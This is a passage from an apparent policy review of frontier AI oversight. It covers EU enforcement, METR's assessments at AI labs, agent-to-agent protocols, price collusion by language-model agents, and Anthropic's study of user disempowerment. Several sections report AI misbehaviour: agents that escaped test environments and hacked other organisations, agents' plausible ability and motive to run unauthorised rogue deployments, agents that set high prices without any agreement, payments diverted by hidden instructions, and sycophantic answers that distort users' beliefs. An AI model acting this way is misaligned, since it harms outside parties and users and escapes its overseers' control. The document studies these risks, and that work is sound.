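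The laws have at least led companies to put their practices in writing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing severe risks. According to the newer document, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Officials who read only the *Frontier Governance Framework* would therefore see only part of how OpenAI makes decisions.

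The EU's powers have grown since Kwon and Casper wrote. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. A dispute soon followed over whether those powers cover a lab's test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents got out of such environments and hacked other organisations' systems. In October, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the AI Act's research exemption covers this testing. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

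Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, an exception that Kwon and Casper consider narrow. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A lab can say that it was testing an unreleased model in a closed environment, which is what Article 2(8) describes. The Commission could answer that the test stopped being closed when the agents reached someone else's computers. The Code's duty to report incidents throughout a model's life would also mean little if incidents before release didn't count.

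If the labs' reading prevails, EU oversight would miss the period when OpenAI itself is least confident in a model's alignment. Even then, the exemption should not cover all internal use, because a model that writes the company's production code every day is hard to describe as an experiment.

### METR's pilot at four labs

Outside assessors have seen more than most regulators because some labs have given them access. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents used inside these companies could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

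The four companies let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR studied the agents' abilities and possible motives, and how well each company's monitoring worked. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR did not report that agents had done this, and starting a small group of unauthorised agents is far easier than keeping it running while the company tries to shut it down.

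The companies let METR publish everything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the report. The pilot also shows that four competitors will accept the same assessor at the same time, which makes openness easier for each of them. But they took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered a single month. By the autumn, labs were using newer models.

OpenAI has since moved towards a longer arrangement. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols for this work include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

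### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR had already worked with Anthropic on a narrower question, whether AI that automates research could lead to catastrophe. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on this question and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The review at least prompted Anthropic to revise its argument, and METR followed with an updated review that took account of changes it expected the company to make.

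For the next, much deeper assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

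In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The same method gave only 1.4 when applied to models from all developers. METR says this difference may arise because its figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

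Even customers who tested every Claude model on the day it came out would have underestimated Anthropic's speed, because much of the acceleration was not visible from outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

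Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI, but calls this a very uncertain judgement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to work out what a doubling would mean for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the lab's methods use that power. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth in capability. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must contribute three times as much as before to double the total growth rate, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that methods improve two to three times as fast as before.

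Better methods require labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, so progress grows with the square root of their product. If only labour increases, doubling progress takes 2² = 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12. The two figures are close, but neither is a measurement, and Cotra's depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power are equally important.

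Even so, a speed-up anywhere near this size is hard to reconcile with the view that AI's role in research is a mundane extension of existing software. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop of experts, describes some observers as holding that view and others as seeing a sign that full automation was coming. METR's results favour the second group on speed, but they provide less evidence about whether people are losing the ability to understand and control what the models produce.

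### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check much of this. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Cotra, the redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is causing most of the current acceleration. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

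The private version of a risk report can be more precise than the public one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

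The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as the point at which AI is dramatically accelerating research, so it mattered more than usual whether the figure fell just above or just below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's deadline for publishing risk analyses could not have revealed this without an assessor who had read both versions.

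### What disclosure changes

The METR assessment gave outsiders a number they couldn't get elsewhere, and some of them changed their minds. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own staff had not expected so much acceleration. An outside figure also makes it harder for a company to decide privately whether it has crossed one of its own thresholds. Within days of the report, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, but the timing alone doesn't show that METR's work prompted the announcement.

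Better procedures cannot fully remove the conflict behind the redactions. Details of how a lab's AI speeds up its research would help the public judge the danger, but they would also help a competitor catch up. Confidential disclosure to a government is the obvious compromise. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators, but not rival labs, the full METR report. California and New York already have confidential channels, but these carry summaries, and a summary could have contained the same sentence about a factor of 2.

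Publishing figures on a lab's speed does not remove the incentives to race in Gan's model, which are the prize for arriving first and the fact that the danger falls partly on others. Publication could make the race worse, because a lab that learns its rival has doubled its pace may decide that it is behind and take more risks, as participants in the race experiment did. There is no evidence that METR's report had this effect. Disclosure might also help labs that wanted to slow down together, because they would need some way to check one another's speed.

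Even if Anthropic fully disclosed its internal use of AI, other labs' internal use would still be hidden, and Anthropic would face the same competitors. Its chief executive, Amodei, already had better information about the company's pace than any outsider. In September, Brinsa reports, he urged all the labs to slow down because AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. METR staff who were inside the company at the time found that Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice the previous rate.

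## Protocols for interactions between AI agents

A lab can log, test and halt the agents it runs internally. But when its agents deal with agents from other companies, nobody sees the whole exchange, and harm can arise even if each agent does what its owner wants. Agent-interaction protocols are shared technical standards for how agents identify themselves, exchange messages and use tools. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which began at Anthropic and connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which began at Google and lets one agent give work to another.

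### How working agents can cause harm together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from the system. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Aligning each agent with its owner won't prevent conflict if the owners want incompatible things. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

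Suppose several hundred cafés use AI agents to buy their coffee, and one agent mistakenly orders 200 kilos instead of 20. The roaster's agent reads this as a surge in demand and raises its price. Other cafés' agents see the increase and stock up before the price rises further. Only the first agent made an error, and the rest responded sensibly to what they saw.

Congestion can occur even when no agent makes an error. If most of the cafés' agents run on the same model, they may all choose the same cheap roaster at the same hour and leave it with more orders than it can fill. A café that gets no coffee could blame the company that sold it the agent, the lab that trained the model, the roaster or the other cafés, and each would have a reasonable defence. Hammond and colleagues call this accountability diffusion.

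They also list seven conditions that make failures more likely: information that one side lacks, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, weak commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and security holes. Later work has extended this scheme. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. Bisconti and colleagues sort collective risks into micro, meso and macro levels. According to a survey in *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, they note that agents' failures can be coordinated or correlated even when each agent follows its local rules.

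Another paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), proposes a governance framework and is more specific about what protocols can do. According to the paper, shared standards and good error handling should reduce miscoordination, because agents that miscoordinate are failing at something they are trying to do. Collusion and conflict are harder to fix this way, because they can serve the agents' goals.

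### One purchase, message by message

Suppose a café owner asks a buyer's agent for 20 kilos of coffee beans by Friday, for at most $400, and the agent finds a roaster the café has never used. Under the July 2026 version of MCP and version 1.0 of A2A, the purchase could go as follows.

1. The buyer's agent calls the café's stock system over MCP to see how much coffee is left. The request names the tool it wants, along with the name and version of the software making the call.
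2. It fetches the roaster's "agent card" from a fixed address on the roaster's website. The card lists what the roaster's agent can do, where to send messages and how to log in.
3. It logs in and asks, in ordinary language, for a price on 20 kilos by Friday. The roaster's agent opens a task, gives it an ID and marks it as working.
4. The roaster's agent looks up stock and prices, perhaps over MCP. The café can't see this step, because A2A doesn't expose another agent's tools, memory or model.
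5. The roaster's agent marks the task as needing input and asks whether the beans should be whole or ground. The buyer's agent answers, and the roaster's agent offers the beans for $380.
6. The roaster's agent has no permission to charge the café, so it marks the task as needing authorisation. The buyer's agent passes the request to the owner, who approves.
7. The money moves through a separate payment system.
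8. The roaster's agent sends an order confirmation and marks the task as completed.

The protocols make this possible between two businesses that use different software and have had no earlier contact, but they leave much for the businesses to settle.

| | What MCP provides | What A2A provides | What companies must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The name and version of the calling software; checks on who issued a login | An agent card, which can carry a signature | Whose credentials to trust |
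| Permission | Tool names that a security filter can check; a way to ask the user during a call | Access checks on every operation; a pause when an agent lacks authority | What an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it |
| Payment | No payment format, though a payment service can be a tool | No payment format | Which payment system to use |
| Records | A logging feature that the project is phasing out | A task's status, history and results | What to keep, and for how long |

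The signature on an agent card lets the café confirm that the card came from the web domain it names, but a fraudulent roaster can also sign a card for its own domain. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* instructs servers to reject requests that lack valid credentials, but A2A Protocol's 2025 documentation leaves the process of obtaining them outside the protocol.

Permission is the least settled part. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a technical post from a project that builds identity software for agents, notes that A2A standardises when an agent asks for authorisation but not what the answer means. Suppose the owner approves the $380 order, and a minute later the roaster's agent reports that only the $395 beans are left. Under the A2A draft, software must not assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task, unless the companies'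 own systems, the issuer of the credential or an extension provides for it. So whether the roaster can charge the extra $15 depends on choices the two businesses or their software suppliers made earlier.

A company can also restrict an agent's tools more easily than its conversations with other agents. Since July, MCP requests have had to name the tool in a header (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a company can block a payment tool without reading the rest of the message. An A2A message has no field for the operation it requests, so the receiving agent has to work that out from the text.

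AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which belongs to an agent, from authority tied to one task. A buyer's agent with standing permission to use a payment tool can buy coffee today and an espresso machine tomorrow. AGNTCY proposes approvals that name the agent, the task and the permitted action, and that expire quickly, but its software doesn't issue them yet. AGNTCY has an interest in drawing attention to a gap that its own products might fill, but the specification openly leaves these matters to others.

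Google has a third standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, for payments. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) reports that Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, and that it relies on cryptographically signed "mandates". A signed mandate could help settle a dispute over whether the owner agreed to pay, but it would not establish whether $380 was a competitive price.

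### Identifiers, incident reports and reversals

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, including IDs for agents, channels for reporting incidents, and ways to undo agents' actions. In the coffee example, an ID would let the café report which agent sold it beans that never arrived, so other buyers could avoid that agent.

An ID helps only if it leads to someone accountable for the agent. AGNTCY uses a signed badge that ties an agent to the organisation that published it, though each buyer still has to decide whether to trust the badge's issuer. The market-focused *Institutional AI* paper mentions attribution and "identity fluidity" as unsolved difficulties. For example, a dishonest seller could retire an agent with a bad record and start an identical one under a new ID. PowerBench found that models refuse some requests more often when the user claims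 to be an agent, so some agents may also avoid identifying themselves as agents.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises two questions about incident reporting: how the people who run a reporting system would cope with a flood of false reports, and who should respond when an agent runs on somebody's own computer instead of a company's servers. A lab can shut down an account on its own service, but it may have no control over a copy of an open model running on the roaster's own computer.

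Undoing an action is harder than stopping one. A2A lets a client ask to cancel a task, but the request may fail, and the roaster's server will return an error if the task has already finished. The café would then need a refund under the roaster's ordinary terms. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls for both a technical means of reversing an agent's actions and a way for people to request a reversal, and cites one system that can return to a previously saved state. Restoring a saved state works best when everything the agent changed is on one system. A bank can reverse a $380 payment, but the roaster may already have roasted the beans and turned away another customer.

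### High prices without an agreement

Identifiers and reversals help when somebody can point to a bad transaction, but in price collusion every transaction may look normal. Researchers call it "autonomous algorithmic collusion" when pricing software reaches prices above the competitive level without being designed to collude.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models collude when setting prices. In each run, two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent received both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. It was given its cost of 1 per unit but had to learn by trial how customers responded to prices. Its instructions were to maximise its user's long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was also software. The agents could communicate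 only through their prices.

If each firm chose its best price for a single round, given the other's, both would charge 1.47 and earn 22.29. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each. High prices are hard to sustain because each firm can gain by undercutting the other. If both charge 1.92 and one drops to 1.60, the experiment's demand formula implies that the cheaper firm earns about 40.5 in that round and the other about 17.3. A firm that expects its rival to retaliate may decide that the one-round gain isn't worth it.

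The main experiment used GPT-4, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Agents set prices above the competitive level under both. One set repeated the emphasis on profit, and agents given it earned close to what a monopolist would. The other added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, and agents given it charged less, about 1.69 on average over the last 50 rounds. A merchant choosing between the two sets would have little reason to expect such different results.

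Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. Over the last 50 rounds, the average price was 1.79, which is 22 percent above the competitive price, and the average profit per firm was 27.19. So the result holds for a much more capable model, though GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's newest.

The agents' written plans suggest that one cause of the high prices was worry about price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices. This is good evidence that the worry raised prices, but it was probably only one of several causes, since the 239 sentences were among more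 than 88,000. The agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, which is how firms can keep each other's prices high.

Better instructions may not solve the problem. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which in theory should make a quick price cut more attractive. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

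This was a simple market with two sellers, no new competitors and a fixed number of rounds, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a real market. Open communication could make the effect worse. Andon Labs tests AI agents in simulated businesses, and Fish and colleagues cite one of its experiments, in which models that could communicate by other means used them to collude.

The experiment did not use MCP or A2A, but the same thing could happen under either. Suppose two roasters have signed agent cards, valid logins, careful access checks and complete records. Each roaster's pricing agent reads its competitor's public price list every morning and updates its own. After a few months, both charge $19 a kilo for coffee that would cost $15.50 if they competed. Neither agent has messaged the other, exceeded its permissions or hidden anything from its owner. The café overpays even though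 its agent also followed the rules, finding the best available offer and getting its owner's approval for the payment.

The records would help an investigator reconstruct the price history, but they would contain no agreement. For the same reason, some familiar remedies for cartels would work poorly here. One is leniency for the first cartel member to confess, which a taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues includes among the human methods that might be adapted for AI. Competition authorities often promise it, but a merchant who never agreed to anything would have nothing to confess.

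### A marketplace of agents

Markets of agents can go wrong in other ways besides sellers' pricing. Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated marketplace in which 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customers' agents could search, send messages, receive offers and pay. The researchers counted a purchase as a success only if it met every requirement, and they measured consumer welfare as the value of successful purchases minus the prices paid.

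When the system gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Performance fell when the agents had to search for themselves. Showing them 100 search results instead of three also reduced consumer welfare, by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

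The order in which offers arrived mattered most. Agents accepted the first offer between 60 and 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues calculate that replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If real agents behaved like this, a restaurant would gain more from faster software than from better food or lower prices. Some models were also vulnerable to fake instructions hidden in a business's description, which often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all such tricks.

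The newest of these models date from 2025, and later ones may compare offers more thoroughly. The agents also could not learn from one purchase to the next, and the data were synthetic. The finding that market design affects what agents do is more likely to hold for later models. A marketplace could hold all offers for 30 seconds and then present them in random order, which would remove the advantage of replying first. The company that runs the marketplace could do this alone, and anyone could verify it by submitting test offers.

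*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear in a group of narrower agents with complementary skills, a possibility it calls "patchwork AGI". Testing each agent separately could then miss what the group can do. The paper proposes "sandbox economies", in which agents deal with one another under market rules, with audits, reputations and human oversight. A sandbox could be sealed off from the ordinary economy or partly open to it.

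*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) adds that such economies may arise by design or spontaneously, and that regulators of high-risk sectors might require agents to perform well in a sealed one before they are deployed. A sealed sandbox could have revealed the bias towards first offers before any customer lost money. An open one would also need rules for prices in the real market and somebody with the authority to enforce them, because the coffee roasters could do business outside the sandbox.

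### Who owns a shared standard

The labs that wrote the two protocols no longer control them alone. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, with Microsoft, Salesforce and others as founding organisations. IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project that also houses MCP. MCP adopted a formal governance structure and working groups in November 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog.

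Official standards work is at an earlier stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a draft that would let software use a web address as its ID. A café's agent could then log in to a new roaster's system without anyone registering it there first. AGNTCY describes two more drafts, one on passing permissions between organisations and one on recording a chain of requests within a single trusted system. All three were still drafts in August 2026. MCP already recommends the web address method and is phasing out the one it would replace, so companies may settle on a practice before the task force has approved it.

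Whoever controls the text of a standard has limited power over its use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's developer software, and the foundation cannot make every developer who uses it update. MCP features keep working for at least 12 months after the decision to retire them. An A2A server can offer version 0.3 alongside 1.0, and a client that names no version is treated as using 0.3. A stricter rule on identity would therefore take effect gradually, and the companies that most needed it would probably adopt it last.

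The companies that adopt a protocol decide much of what it means in practice. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, for example, either of two general permissions is enough both to fetch a detailed agent card and to delete a notification setting. A more cautious company could require a separate permission for each action. American prosecutors also focus on the adopters. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." In his view, a company can't claim to take competition law seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

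A lab can own some narrower actions, such as making its shopping agent refuse unsigned agent cards and ask the user before every payment. An outsider could check both by setting up a fake shop. If other labs didn't follow, their agents would buy from more sellers with fewer interruptions, and some customers would switch to them.

A lab could also test whether its models set high prices before release and publish the results. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents together, and labs could reuse the two-firm experiment to do so. A model trained to compete harder would not necessarily lose customers. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm's agent the instructions that led to higher prices and the other's the more competitive instructions, the more competitive agent earned more. A merchant might therefore be content with the competitive model. But in the main experiment, firms earned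 more in total when both used the high-price instructions, so a software company that sold pricing agents to every roaster in town would have a reason to choose the model that sets higher prices.

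## Measuring disempowerment in a lab's own user conversations

An agent that buys coffee makes a small decision for its owner. People also ask AI models whether to leave a partner, whether a colleague is plotting against them, and what to write to an estranged parent. A lab has records of these conversations but not of how much a government still depends on its citizens, so the first large study of disempowerment in real AI use looked at individual chats.

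### From a society to a single chat

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped develop the gradual disempowerment argument, worked with Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic on *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). They were interested in every form of disempowerment, but privacy restrictions limited them to one transcript at a time, so they defined a narrower kind. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

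Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which would distort their view of reality. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they care more about the forest, which would distort their value judgment. Or the person might understand the facts and their own values but, for lack of time, submit a comment drafted by the model that misstates their position, which would distort only their action.

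The definition excludes some things people might call disempowerment. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars doesn't count as disempowered, because they can still perceive the world accurately and act on their values. Deferring to a trusted expert doesn't count in itself either.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

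### How often it happened

The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed chats with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and chats in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each type of distortion. The researchers studied machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations, so they did not need to read any individual's chats. Anthropic published the resulting rates in its summary of the study.

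| Type of distortion potential | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The model confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the model | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

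When Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5 with human raters, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, especially when severe cases are rare. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases of reality distortion as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe cases in the table. The rates are therefore better treated as rough estimates than as exact figures.

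Sharma and colleagues estimate that 0.076 percent of conversations have severe reality distortion potential. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the volume they assume in their own example, would have 76,000 such conversations a day (100,000,000 × 0.00076). The number of people harmed may be lower, because one user may have several of these conversations and many may lead to no harm. The estimate assumes that the chatbot's users and answers resemble Claude's.

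The study found some signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some users had sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a model's advice have little reason to return and say so.

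The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Users usually asked for the answers they got, such as a verdict on a partner or a message they could send word for word, and in most of the flagged conversations they accepted the answer with little resistance.

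### Users approved of it

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or down, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, so the new models alone probably do not explain it.

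People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude. The people leaving ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users complain about them, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations. The trend is therefore weak evidence about Claude's users as a whole.

Users gave a thumbs up to all three types of potentially disempowering conversation more often than to the average conversation. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the model's advice or adopted its value judgments against their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false.

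This could affect training, because labs often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people would prefer, then reward the chatbot for answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. Choosing answers this way did not much change how common disempowering ones were. Ordinary preference training may not make the problem worse, but it does not seem to fix it either.

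### What Anthropic changed

A lab with these measurements could change its training data, warn users, or have the model check in with people who rely on it heavily. Anthropic also suggests safeguards that follow a user over time, because its existing ones mostly apply to one exchange at a time and may miss a habit that develops over weeks. Such safeguards would reduce users' privacy, since the lab would have to link a person's most private conversations to one another.

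The best evidence of a lab acting on such data concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Sycophancy was also the most common cause of reality distortion potential in the December sample. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them overall and in 25 percent of those about relationships. It was sycophantic about twice as often when users pushed back.

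Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to write artificial conversations about relationships. During training, Claude gave two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's published constitution. To test the resulting models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which an older model had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic answers about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

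Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models. The test also measured sycophancy rather than the three kinds of distortion, so it does not show whether the December rates have fallen. A model may write a breakup message on request without flattering anyone, and Anthropic considers reducing sycophancy necessary but insufficient.

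Claude was most sycophantic in conversations about spirituality, at 38 percent, and sometimes played along as a fortune teller. According to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), Anthropic left this problem for later because spirituality made up less than 5 percent of the guidance conversations. That is a sensible way to reduce the total number of bad answers, but it does little for people who ask about spirituality.

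### An outside test

Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions for other labs to use, but outsiders cannot repeat the December study because Anthropic's data is private. They can still test the models directly. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that the researchers thought would support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future. One AI model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another scored the responses.

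| Behaviour | The simulated user's message | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Ranks an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
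| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 percent. They were more likely than others to steer the palindrome lover towards the money. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent on deferring important decisions and xAI's averaged 17.8 percent, so a user who wants a model to decide for them can easily find one that will.

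A lab's newer models can also be worse than its older ones at maintaining social boundaries. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent on this measure, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. Since the older models had done well, the drop was not due to a technical limit. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives to stop building models that refuse close relationships, though they have no direct evidence of Anthropic's reasons.

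The newest models tested date from 2025, and each test was a single message in English. The scores also depend on disputed ideas about agency. A well-informed adult who asks for a recommendation may reasonably want one, yet a model loses marks for giving it. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves advise labs not to train models to maximise the scores.

### Well served, but less needed

Even perfect results on both kinds of measurement would leave most of the societal worry unaddressed. Suppose a payroll clerk called Ines spends a year asking Claude about her lease, her mother's diet and a local election. Claude corrects her mistakes, asks what matters to her, and drafts letters that express what she means. A classifier would rate every conversation "none" for disempowerment.

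During the same year, Ines's employer hands most of its payroll work to AI agents and keeps two of its eleven clerks. Her political party starts using AI callers and no longer needs her to volunteer on Saturdays. Her government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages. Ines fully understands all this, but she has less to bargain with than a year earlier, and her chats with Claude did not cause the change.

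The study's definition deliberately excludes her situation. Sharma and colleagues count people as empowered if they see clearly and act on their values, even if the world does not suit those values. They also say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

There is still a good argument that individual reliance is part of the process. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with AI alone. Suppose a newspaper's editors let a model write their opinion columns, and the columns sell better although they no longer reflect what the editors believe. Other newspapers may have to do the same to survive. Each editor has then lost some control over their own words, and public debate has shifted in a way none of them chose.

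The effect on culture may also be hard to notice. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise a loss of economic or political power, but that a cultural shift changes the preferences they would use to judge it. The favourable ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs fit this argument. The argument is difficult to test because users could be content either because nothing is wrong or because the shift has already happened.

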